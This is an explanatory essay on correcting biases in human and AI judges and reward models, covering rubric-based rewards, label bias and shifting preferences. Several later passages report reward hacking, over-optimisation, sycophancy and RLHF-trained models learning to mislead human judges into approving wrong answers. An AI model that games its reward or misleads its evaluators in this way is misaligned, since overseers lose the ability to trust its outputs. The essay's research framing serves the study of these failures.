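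Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described the main limit of the method in a 1965 book that Goldberg quotes. Fitting one model to several judges removes each judge's fluctuations and some personal quirks. But if the judges share a misconception about a cue and weight it badly, the model will weight it badly too.

For example, suppose quality depends only on the number of correct steps, so the weight on length in the engineer's equation is pure bias, and every engineer at the company has the same bias. Suppose also that the number of correct steps has a standard deviation of 1, length has a standard deviation of 100 words, and the two are unrelated. Each engineer's noise has a standard deviation of 1.

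| Source of ratings | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|
| One engineer | 0.67 |
| Linear model of that engineer | 0.89 |
| Average of a very large number of engineers | 0.89 |
| Equal weights on correct steps and length | 0.71 |
| Linear model with the weight on length set to zero | 1.00 |

The model does much better than a single engineer, but more ratings can't raise it above 0.89. Equal weights do worse than the engineers' weights here because they give a worthless cue even more influence.

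Removing the noise makes the choice worse for some pairs. Suppose one answer has three correct steps and 400 words, and another has four correct steps and 150 words. The equation scores them 7 and 6.75, so it always picks the first, which is worse. With normally distributed noise, an engineer would choose the better answer 43% of the time by luck. A majority vote among many engineers would also remove the noise, and so would favor the worse answer too. Armstrong describes a similar problem in academic publishing. Experiments have found that reviewers are biased against surprising new findings, so he writes that researchers with such findings should hope the reviewing system is unreliable.

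Something similar may have happened in the one comparison where, by Armstrong's count, the model did worse than the judges. Interviewers for the Israeli military rated conscripts' chances of success, and researchers later checked the ratings against records of disciplinary offences. The interviewers' ratings had a validity of 0.230, and their models' ratings had a validity of 0.216. The interviewers had favoured conscripts who seemed independent, though there was no reason to expect independence to predict good discipline. In Armstrong's view, the models applied this wrong rule consistently.

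The fitted weights can show what judges respond to. In one of the earliest examples, published in 1917, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. A linear model's predictions closely matched their ratings but had little relation to the actual yield, and its weights showed that the experts had relied too much on the length of the ear.

Finding that the weight was too large required knowing the yield as well as the ratings. Armstrong gives a more recent case, in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. The psychiatrists treated suspiciousness as a warning sign, and it correlated 0.49 with their predictions but −0.03 with actual assaults. The researchers could calculate the second correlation only because the hospital had recorded who attacked someone.

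## Reward models as models of their judges

A reward model predicts people's judgments from features of the answers, just as an equation fitted to an engineer's ratings does on a smaller scale. A reward model is therefore a bootstrapped judge, except that it copies the pooled choices of many people rather than one person's.

Like other models of judges, a reward model filters out random error but learns bias. Suppose that when one answer is correct and the other is wrong, judges pick the correct one 80% of the time and err at random on the rest. A reward model trained on many such pairs can't predict the errors, so it learns to score the correct answer higher every time. This is how a model can outperform the people it copies, as most of Goldberg's models did. But if judges pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model also learns to score the longer answer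 higher every time. In the labels, the preference for length differs from the preference for correctness only in being weaker.

### Where the likeness ends

A linear model of a judge loses any insight that a weighted sum can't express. A neural reward model can keep some of it. It can learn that detail improves a repair guide but worsens a yes-or-no answer, or that one command in an otherwise good answer would delete the customer's files. This weakens the main objection to bootstrapping. But the network can also learn equally complex biases, such as favoring confident answers only on topics that judges can't check.

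A neural reward model also learns its own cues. Goldberg's psychologists and the models of them worked from the same 11 test scores. A reward model has no such list and can use anything in the text that predicts the labels, including patterns the judges never consciously noticed.

The most important difference is that developers optimise against the reward model. Psychiatric patients didn't change their questionnaire answers to suit Goldberg's equations, so a slightly wrong weight only made the predictions slightly worse. Training changes a policy's answers to raise their scores, and the policy can end up producing answers unlike any that the judges saw.

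### Rewards built from named features

A developer can give up some of the network's flexibility and go back to the analyst's equation:

reward = w₁ × (score on feature 1) + w₂ × (score on feature 2) + …

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues built an early version in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023). They had a language model score each answer on 13 features, such as readability, factual accuracy and whether it had enough detail, and added length as a fourteenth. They then fitted a logistic regression that used the differences between two answers' feature scores to predict which answer people had chosen.

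The equation has only 14 weights, so it can't overfit to the errors in individual labels. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate sets of 10,000 labels and found that two linear models gave new answers much more similar scores than two standard reward models did. The linear models needed a little over 500 labels to become consistent. When each kind of model picked the best of 16 answers, an AI judge preferred the linear model's pick to a random answer 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a standard reward model based on the same network. On a second dataset the two were nearly level, at 58% and 56%.

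The weights are also easy to read. On one dataset of human choices, with GPT-3.5 scoring the features, the weight was 0.235 for sufficient detail and 0.187 for factual accuracy. Since all the features were on a standard scale, an unusually detailed answer gained more than an unusually accurate one. A developer who disagrees with that preference can change the weights. In a neural reward model, the same preference would be spread across a huge number of parameters.

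A developer can also change the effect of one cue by subtracting a penalty from an existing reward, but must first estimate that effect in a model whose other cues are unknown. The regression estimates all the weights together, so each weight describes one feature with the other named features held fixed.

### From a constitution to 89 weights

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried this on a much larger scale. They started from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how the models should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into a rubric of 329 items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and notes for the grader. About 60% of the items concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

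Some behaviours can't be identified from a single answer. If an assistant praises a poem, it may be sycophantic, or the poem may deserve the praise. To score sycophancy, the grader therefore also gets a fresh answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the assistant's verdict has changed.

Many items, such as those about extreme dangers, hardly ever applied to the test prompts. The researchers kept 89 items, consisting of those whose scores varied enough to be informative and those whose weights they planned to change. They then worked with three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored candidate answers on the 89 items. It also read the whole constitution and ranked the same candidates by choosing the best, then the best of the rest, and so on. The researchers fitted the weights to about 800 such rankings per model, using an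 extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(an answer is chosen next) = exp(its reward) / (sum of exp(reward) over the answers still left)

AI models supplied both the feature scores and the rankings, so the result is a bootstrapped AI judge. On prompts where helpfulness conflicted with avoiding harm, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with five neural reward models on how to rank answers about as closely as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS and on other kinds of prompts.

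The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, meaning that Gemma's rankings were biased towards sycophantic answers even though it had just read the constitution. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

Gaebler and colleagues then lowered the reward for sycophancy in all three models:

new reward = old reward − k × SD of old reward × (sycophancy score + performative independence score)

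The researchers call leaning away from what the user wants to hear "performative independence." Without the term that covers it, a policy could avoid the penalty by contradicting everyone. They trained the model to imitate the candidate answer with the highest new reward for each training prompt.

In the test, each trained model rated a piece of writing from 1 to 5 twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The training material consisted of poems and maths solutions, but the gap also shrank for written arguments. With strong penalties, the gap was smaller than that of every existing model in the comparison. It didn't disappear, partly because the grader sometimes rated sycophantic answers as less sycophantic than they were. Scores on tests of general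 knowledge and instruction-following didn't consistently fall as the penalty grew.

### Fixing the signs in advance

Correcting Gemma's weight by hand requires someone to notice that it is wrong. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which good behaviours could only get weights of zero or more, and bad ones weights of zero or less. The rankings still determined how much each item mattered, but they couldn't cause a bad behaviour to be rewarded. Results were similar to those from the unconstrained version. The constraint is weaker than a penalty, because if the data would give sycophancy a positive weight, the constrained weight will usually be zero, and sycophancy will be neither rewarded nor penalised.

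Dawes also fixed the direction of each cue in advance when he tested random weights. That doesn't work for a cue like length, where more can be better or worse. The rubric avoids this problem by splitting such cues into two items, such as one for feedback that is too harsh and another for feedback that is too soft, and both can safely have negative weights. A developer could split length the same way, into "leaves out needed steps" and "repeats itself". Dawes's results also suggest a simple baseline that gives all items weights of equal size and the right sign, and uses no preference labels.

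### Why leaving out a feature can help

A developer can also keep a bias out of the reward by leaving out the feature the bias depends on. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows when the usual advice to give a model all available data is wrong.

For example, the engineer from the previous section gives ratings that rise by 1 for each correct step and by 0.5 for each 100 words, although only the steps improve an answer. As before, steps, length (in hundreds of words) and the engineer's noise are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. An analyst with plenty of ratings fits one model on steps alone and another on steps and length.

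| Cues in the model | Mean squared error in predicting the ratings | Mean squared error in predicting quality |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 1.25 | 0 |
| Correct steps and length | 1.00 | 0.25 |

(The second column of errors assumes that ratings and quality have the same average.) Adding length to the model makes it better at predicting the engineer's ratings but worse at predicting quality. An analyst who can test only against ratings will therefore choose the model that is worse at predicting quality.

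The general result is

increase in error on the truth = (decrease in error on the labels) − 2 × (average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the truth, among cases that match on the other features)

In the example the covariance is zero, because length does not help predict quality once the number of steps is known. The 0.25 improvement on the labels therefore adds 0.25 to the error on the truth. Adding a feature reduces error on the truth only if the covariance is more than half of the improvement on the labels. If the only error in the labels is independent noise, adding features does not increase error on the truth, given enough data.

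In the paper's main illustration, courts want to predict crime but have data only on arrests. If two people have the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of crimes. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests therefore raises its prediction for them, even though they have probably offended less. With the paper's simulation settings, and assuming that neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, adding neighbourhood cuts the squared error for arrests from 0.95 to 0.84 but raises the error for actual offending from 0.98 to 1.14. Always guessing the average would give an error of 1.

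Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same effect in health-care data, using a synthetic copy of real patient records. They trained two models to predict patients' future medical costs, as a stand-in for how ill they would be. One used 150 predictors, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many patients the programme could take.

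This changes how to interpret improvements in reward models. The extra cues that Oprea and Bâra added to their models improved predictions of human choices, but the models could still have become worse at recognising good answers.

### Admissions scores with a known bias

It is hard to decide which features to leave out when the truth is unknown. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, instead listed the features a judge should use. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each scored from 4 to 20 by admissions staff, and treated these scores as the truth. They then created biased copies of the scores, raising men's by b points on average and lowering women's by the same amount.

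They first represented each application by about 1,000 numbers, mostly embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a text. They fitted a regression to the biased scores and used a language model to create a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar signs of gender. The bias of the regression is the average difference between its predictions for the two versions. With enough data,

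bias of the regression = bias with unbiased labels + 2b × (rise in the estimated chance that the applicant is a man when the application is changed from female to male)

A model can inherit a bias towards men only to the extent that its inputs reveal who is a man. The embeddings revealed this almost perfectly, and the last term in brackets was 0.912. With unbiased labels, the model's bias was −0.67, a slight lean against men. The formula therefore gives men an advantage of about 1.2 points when b = 1. With b = 2.5, the advantage is about 3.9 points, and the top fifth of applicants by predicted score contained almost no women.

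After names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender were removed from the applications, a model could still rank a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman 81% of the time.

Isley and colleagues then replaced the embeddings with 396 measures that the admissions staff considered important, such as grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of recommendations. A language model extracted these from the applications. Regressions on these measures had almost no gender bias at any value of b, and the applicants they ranked highest had the best original scores. As the theory predicts, the embeddings predicted the biased scores better than the measures did, but the original scores less well.

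This was a favourable test, because the added bias depended only on gender, which the rubric omits, and the staff whose scores counted as the truth had helped to write the rubric. Real judges may also undervalue legitimate parts of an application. In an example from the paper, women are more likely to have done public service. If judges underrate women, a regression on their scores will give public service too little weight, and the rubric will pass on some of the bias.

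### Stereotyped labels for a language model

Gaebler and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. Each prompt describes a person and asks which of two jobs would suit them, one in a field where women hold at least 90% of the jobs and one in a field where they hold at most 10%. Each description comes in two versions that differ only in the name and pronouns. The researchers took AI rankings of the two recommendations and flipped each one that went against the stereotype with probability q. With q = 0, between 52% and 58% of the preferences matched the stereotype, and with q = 1 they all did.

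They fitted rubric rewards to these labels and fine-tuned five neural reward models on them. They then used each reward model to choose the training answers for a policy. As q rose, policies trained with the neural rewards gave many more stereotyped recommendations, including for films, which were not part of the training. Policies trained with the rubric rewards hardly changed.

A reward model could learn the stereotype directly only from a feature that is high when a woman gets the typically female job and a man the typically male one, and the rubric has no such feature. The rubric's discrimination item records whether the recommendation depends on gender, but not which gender it favours. A positive weight on that item could still reward stereotypes if most unequal treatment is stereotyped. The sign constraint would rule out a positive weight, but in practice the rewards were stable with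 or without the constraint.

The comparison wasn't quite even because the neural models were fine-tuned only on 400 of the altered hiring pairs, while the rubric weights came from 200 such pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other tests. That additional data may explain some of the rubric's stability.

### How the bias can come back

Leaving a cue out of the rubric works badly if the rubric includes features correlated with it. Suppose judges overrate length by 0.5 for each standard deviation, and the rubric has no item for length but has one for the number of examples, which adds nothing to quality and has a correlation of 0.6 with length. If neither is related to the other items, the regression will give examples a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which carries over part of the length bias. A sign constraint won't prevent this, because giving examples seems good and the constraint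 would therefore allow a positive weight. If length were in the rubric, it would get the full 0.5 and examples would get zero, and the developer could then delete the weight on length. Once someone has thought of a cue, measuring it and editing its weight is therefore often safer than leaving it out.

Bias can also enter through the feature scores. If the AI grader overrates the accuracy of long answers, the reward will favour length through its weight on accuracy, even though every weight looks reasonable. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a test environment for this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They gave an AI grader known biases and observed when a policy started to exploit them.

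In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors grow. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using a separate weighted checklist for each question. At regular intervals, they took the checklist credit the model had newly gained and calculated what share of that credit three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected.

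| Model that graded the answers in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker grader, the policy was mostly learning how to get credit it didn't deserve. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of the gain. The graders' most common errors were giving full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement and crediting points that the answer had never made.

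A better grader doesn't help with qualities that the checklist omits. When a model was trained with the stronger grader, AI judges that used the checklists still preferred it to the original model, but judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because most checklist items reward the presence of something, so a longer answer with more claims satisfies more of them, which brings back the length bias even without human judges who prefer long answers.

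Another weakness of adding up weighted scores, described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is that easy items can make up for a vital one. Suppose the correct dose of a drug has a weight of 5, and six minor items have a weight of 1 each. An answer with the wrong dose and all the minor items scores 6 out of 11, while one with only the correct dose scores 5. A developer can group items so that an answer gets credit only if it meets all of them, though this makes the equation more complicated. Another proposal, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), omits some items at random during training so that the policy can't rely on the same ones throughout. It also has a stronger judge regrade the policy's answers every 20 steps.

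The favourable results for the 89-item reward come from much gentler optimisation. Gaebler and colleagues chose among two to nine prepared answers per prompt and trained the policy to imitate the winners, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues let a policy search freely for high-scoring answers. Gaebler and colleagues say that reward hacking under stronger optimisation remains an open question. Go and colleagues optimised somewhat harder, choosing the best of up to 256 answers. The scores of their linear models also drifted away from those of the reference model, though later than a standard reward model's scores did.

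### Who decides which weights are wrong

A weight shows what sways the judges, but someone still has to decide whether it should. The constitution had already settled this for sycophancy, but other cases are less clear. Gaebler and colleagues also changed the weights on liberal and conservative arguments, and the models' answers shifted in whichever direction the researchers chose, even on political topics outside the training data. This kind of edit can therefore introduce a political slant as well as remove one. Raising the weights on helpfulness made the answers both more helpful and more harmful, and the researchers say their method doesn't determine the right balance.

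The weight on detail in the earlier model is even harder to correct. A developer who lowers it because 0.235 looks too high replaces the judges' opinion with their own, and the labels can't show which is right. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of cases, perhaps too few to train a model on, and using them to decide which features to keep. A developer could similarly use expert labels here. A regression with 14 weights needs only a few hundred labels to become fairly stable, so the developer could fit the same equation to experts' choices and see whether they also value detail more than accuracy.

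## When the bias changes over time

A correction fitted to last year's judgments assumes that this year's judgments have the same biases. If the biases have changed, the correction can make the judgments less accurate.

Nonstationarity means that the relation between judgments and the criterion, or the things being judged, change over time. In preference data, judges may tire, learn or get new instructions, and training deliberately changes the answers they judge. A shared trend in judgments and outcomes can also hide a constant bias, as in the earlier example of monthly sales.

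### When the judges change

Suppose the support company retrains its raters by adding a guide to the rating form that explains what each score means. Users become less generous and stop giving extreme scores, so their immediate ratings now average 6, with a standard deviation of 1. The ratings a week later still average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation is still 0.5. By Theil's formula, the mean squared error of the immediate ratings is now

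(6 − 6)² + (1 − 0.5 × 2)² + (1 − 0.5²) × 2² = 0 + 0 + 3 = 3

The guide has removed both straight-line biases. If the company goes on using its old correction, 2.5 + 0.5 × rating, the corrected ratings average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the error is

(5.5 − 6)² + (0.5 − 1)² + 3 = 3.5

The old correction now makes the ratings worse. It takes both changes together to do this.

| Change in the immediate ratings | Error, uncorrected | Error, old correction | Error, refitted correction |
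|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Average falls to 6 | 4 | 3.25 | 3 |
| Standard deviation falls to 1 | 4 | 3.25 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

If only one of the two biases disappears, the old line still removes more error than it adds.

### How far a bias can move before correction does harm

Blanc calculated the break-even points. When only the average of the judgments shifts, the old line adds (b × shift)² to the error that remains after a perfect correction. When only the correlation shifts, it adds (shift × SD of outcomes)². Correction does harm once this addition exceeds the bias in the uncorrected judgments, which gives

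largest safe shift in the average = √(mean bias + regression bias) / b

largest safe shift in the correlation = √(mean bias + regression bias) / (SD of outcomes)

The two biases are the squared terms of Theil's formula, measured after the change. The thresholds leave out the extra error from estimating the line on a small sample.

In the second row of the table, the average has fallen to 6 and everything else is the same. The mean bias is gone and the regression bias is 1, so the safe shift is 1 / 0.5, or 2 points. The ratings moved by only 1 point, so the old correction still helps. If the ratings had originally averaged 9, the old correction would now do harm.

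If users have no mean bias, the old correction does harm once the correlation rises above 0.75, because a slope of 0.5 then gives the ratings too little weight. With a lasting mean bias of 1 point, the old correction would break even at a perfect correlation and help at any lower one. In this example, a fall in the correlation makes the correction too weak but never harmful.

Blanc concludes that large biases make correction more robust to change, while nearly unbiased forecasts leave little room for error. This is reassuring if a bias shrinks a little, but less so if it could vanish, because the thresholds depend on the bias left after the change, which nobody knows in advance. If a developer replaces a vendor whose raters strongly favoured long answers with one whose raters don't, the old correction for length will introduce an error as large as the bias it used to remove.

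### Giving old data less weight

A forecaster who expects change can fit the line mainly to recent cases. In *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997), Goodwin compared this discounted method with Theil's original method on forecasts by 100 people. The series they extended varied in how noisy they were and in whether the underlying pattern changed. Theil's method worked best on noisy series but seriously reduced accuracy on some others. The discounted method significantly improved accuracy where the pattern changed or became easier to see over time, and it never made the forecasts significantly worse.

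Discounting has a cost, because giving old cases less weight leaves less data to estimate the line. If there is one case per period and each counts d times as much as the next, a long history is worth about

effective number of cases = (1 + d) / (1 − d)

With d = 0.91, this comes to 21 cases, even if the company has thousands. With d = 0.8 it is 9, and with d = 0.67 it is 5. By the earlier calculation for the support company, the expected error is about 3.3 with 21 cases and 3.9 with 9. With 5 cases it is about 5.4, which is worse than leaving the ratings alone. These figures are rough because a weighted regression doesn't behave exactly like an unweighted one on fewer cases.

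Goodwin's method tries several discounts and picks the one that would have best predicted the last 12 known outcomes. When Blanc applied it to the cash-flow forecasts described earlier, it mostly made no difference or increased the error. It clearly helped only where Blanc had left a trend in the series. Once Blanc had removed the trend or yearly pattern, weighting all past cases equally did at least as well.

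Blanc also tried to find the dates on which biases had changed. The method splits the history wherever separate regressions fit much better than a single one, with a penalty for each extra split, and then reduces the weight of everything before the last split. This brought no clear benefit either. Blanc doubts that the biases had stayed the same, since the data covered six years at a large company, where some forecasters had probably changed jobs. The likelier explanation is that changes are hard to detect in short series, and detecting one falsely reduces the weight of good data.

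The two sets of results are compatible. Goodwin's experiment included series in which the pattern really changed, and discounting helped there. In the company data, change was probably present but too small or too hard to locate for discounting to be worth the loss of data.

### A shared trend can hide a bias

In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule described the problem of spurious relationships, in which two series that both grow over time correlate strongly even when neither contains any information about the other. Blanc uses an artificial example to show how this affects correction. Forecasts and outcomes both climb from about 0 to above 30, and the fitted line is 0.18 + 0.99 × forecast, which makes the forecasts look almost unbiased. After removing the trend, the slope is 0, because the forecaster knew only that the series was growing.

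Blanc proves that a stronger shared trend hides more of the regression bias. This may explain why, in Goodwin's experiment, the plain correction did badly on series with a steady trend and little noise. Goodwin attributed that result to the way people extend trends.

AI developers create this kind of trend whenever they pool data from successive versions of a model. Suppose the support company has released five versions of its assistant, each scoring 1 point higher than the last in both immediate and later ratings. The slope within each version is still 0.5, but a regression on all five gives 0.67, so the immediate ratings look more reliable than they are.

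The same thing can reverse a correction for length. Suppose each version also writes answers 50 words longer than the last, while length within a version has a standard deviation of 100 words and no effect on quality. The coefficient on length in the pooled regression is then 0.67 points per 100 words. An analyst who trusted that figure would leave a bias towards long answers in place, believing that those answers deserved their higher ratings. Subtracting each version's average rating and average length from its data before fitting the line avoids both errors.

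### How much do people's preferences shift?

The best measurements come from a different kind of choice, in which people decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions of 60 choices over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

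On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when the choice was hard. Much of this could be occasion noise. But models fitted to a person's separate sessions also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the time between sessions), which pure noise would not produce.

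For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, a model trained on one session made more errors as the number of later choices grew. This increase was significant for three of the four sessions used for training. It was smaller for everyone else.

A different group gave steady answers but came to rely more heavily on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or working out what they think, which would make the later ones better. An analyst can't tell which happened from the choices alone, and so has to decide which period to trust before correcting for drift.

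There is less evidence about people who judge AI answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to audit preference data for changes in "rater state", meaning a judge's mood, attention and self-control while working. They hypothesize that judges under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and put off giving advice.

Researchers and journalists have documented strain in related jobs. Content moderators and safety labellers have worked through large volumes of violent and abusive material with little psychological support. Some of them may also compare AI answers for the same vendors, and preference work can involve prompts about abuse or self-harm. Nobody has shown that these conditions are common in preference work or that they change the labels.

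The proposal can be tested, though. Judges should favor validating answers more as they see more distressing material, but only companies with records on individual judges can check this. In the trained models, the pattern should appear on prompts about distress or loneliness and be nearly absent on neutral questions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count stable labels over time as evidence against the hypothesis, after allowing for topic, model version and changes in instructions. If the hypothesis is right, one average correction would be too weak for some labels and too strong for others, because the bias would depend on the topic and on what the judge had read that week.

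Labelling instructions are certain to change, but developers at least know when they change. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chatbot. When one version began to overuse emoji, its developers changed the guidelines for the people labelling its answers. After that change, any emoji correction fitted to the earlier labels would have needed refitting.

### When training changes the answers

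Even if judges never change, a correction can fail because the policy starts to write different answers. In an invented example, extra detail helps up to a point, and the judges see equal numbers of answers at every length from 100 to 300 words. Over that range, a reward that rises by 1 point per 100 words is off by at most 0.2 points. Training then makes the answers longer.

| Length of answer | Reward | True quality |
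|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 5.9 | 6 |
| 400 words | 7.9 | 7 |
| 600 words | 9.9 | 6 |
| 800 words | 11.9 | 3 |

A trusted sample drawn from the original answers would not have revealed this, because longer answers were better in that set and experts would have said so. More labels would not have helped either, because they would only have made the estimate of the same line more precise. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that if the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, one of the field's most important open problems is finding the conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward stays safe.

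The standard demonstration, cited in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and many other works, is an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised a policy against a second reward model that approximated it. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score began to fall while the other kept rising, as in the table. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that a gap between the two scores opened for every size of reward model Gao and colleagues tested.

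*CharacterFlywheel* reports results from real people's labels. The developers collected comparisons in batches and retrained their reward model after each batch. The table gives the share of human choices that each reward model predicted correctly in conversations with a fixed history.

| Newest data in training | Batch of 23 September 2024 | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
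| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Within a month, the September model lost most of its advantage over guessing. In live conversations, where each reply depends on the earlier ones, models correctly predicted only 50–55% of choices in later batches. Some of the gap in accuracy may arise because choices are easier to predict when they come from a batch that contributed to the training data.

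In the bottom row, the December model predicts the September choices as well as the September model did. A single model could hardly fit both periods so well if judges had changed their minds about the same kinds of answers. The developers also say that they kept the labelling guidelines largely constant. So accuracy probably fell because the conversations and answers had changed, and the older models had not been trained to score the new ones.

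Version 12 of the chatbot also shows over-optimisation in a released product. The reward model for user conversations scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. A second reward model, for internal conversations, scored them higher in only 43.7%. In a randomised test with real users, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%, after rising by 18.2% with version 11. Engagement is a questionable criterion for what is good for users, but the developers had chosen it, and the first reward model's scores no longer tracked it.

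Old labels can also become outdated for training even though they are still correct. *StalePO* (2026) describes translation companies that pay people to edit machine translations and record the edited version as better. When a stronger system replaces the old one, the edited translations are still better than the originals but usually worse than the new system's output, except on a few points where it remains weak. Training the new system to imitate them would make it worse overall.

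### When judges make more mistakes after training

Training can also change how often judges are wrong, because it rewards answers that persuade them, whether or not those answers are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In one, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

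| Task | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but approval rose by 6 to 14 points. In the first row, the judges were less accurate after RLHF than random guessing would have been.

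An error rate that moves this much would ruin a correction. For example, a developer might know that judges approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If judges approve 60% of all answers, the developer can work out that half are right. If training then raises approval of wrong answers to 65% and changes nothing else, judges will approve 72.5% of all answers. Using the old rates, the developer would conclude that 81% are right, when the true figure is still 50%.

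Researchers dispute how typical these results are. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the stories. A policy trained under these conditions can learn only to make its answers sound right. With full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

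Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human part of the study. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' figures therefore show how far judges' errors can rise when the reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones, and probably overstate the rise in well-run training. But developers sometimes face the same situation when judges cannot check a claim.

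An experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of political questions, vague wording became about 10% more common, empty rhetoric 6%, and unverified claims and true but misleading statements about 4% each.

### Keeping a correction up to date

Refitting after every round of training can restore accuracy, as it did for the chatbot's reward models, but each new policy again moves away from the answers that its reward model learned from. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds using a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

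Each refit of a bias correction also needs new trusted labels on a representative sample of the current policy's answers. In the earlier example with 400 expert-labelled pairs, the gap between raters and experts had a standard error of 1.8 points. The change in that gap between two successive rounds therefore has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a developer can't reliably detect a change in bias smaller than about 5 points.

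Pooling the new sample with the previous one could save money. Pooling two samples of 400 halves the variance, but if the bias has moved by D points, the pooled estimate is off by D / 2. Pooling therefore improves accuracy only if the bias has moved by less than about 2.5 points. A movement of 3 or 4 points is large enough to make pooling a mistake but too small to show up clearly in the data. Blanc had much the same difficulty with the company forecasts when trying to learn how quickly to discount old cases.

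Discounting old preference labels is cheaper, since it needs no experts. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) reduces each label's weight according to its age when training a policy. The method did better than ordinary training when preferences changed and equally well when they didn't, although the changes were artificial, such as a switch from one reward model to another partway through the data. Goodwin's method also discounts old data, but it pairs judgments with outcomes, so recent outcomes show the current bias. Son and colleagues instead treat the newest judgments as the target, so the newest judges' labels get the most weight even if those judges are tired or easier to fool.

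A developer can also monitor the residuals, which are the differences between outcomes and corrected judgments. After the support company adds its guide, the later ratings exceed the corrected ones by half a point on average. The residuals have a standard deviation of 1.8, so about 50 followed-up answers are enough to detect this shift. The residuals also rise with the immediate rating, which shows that the slope is now too low. Both signals arrive a week late, and the delay might be years for advice about careers or health.

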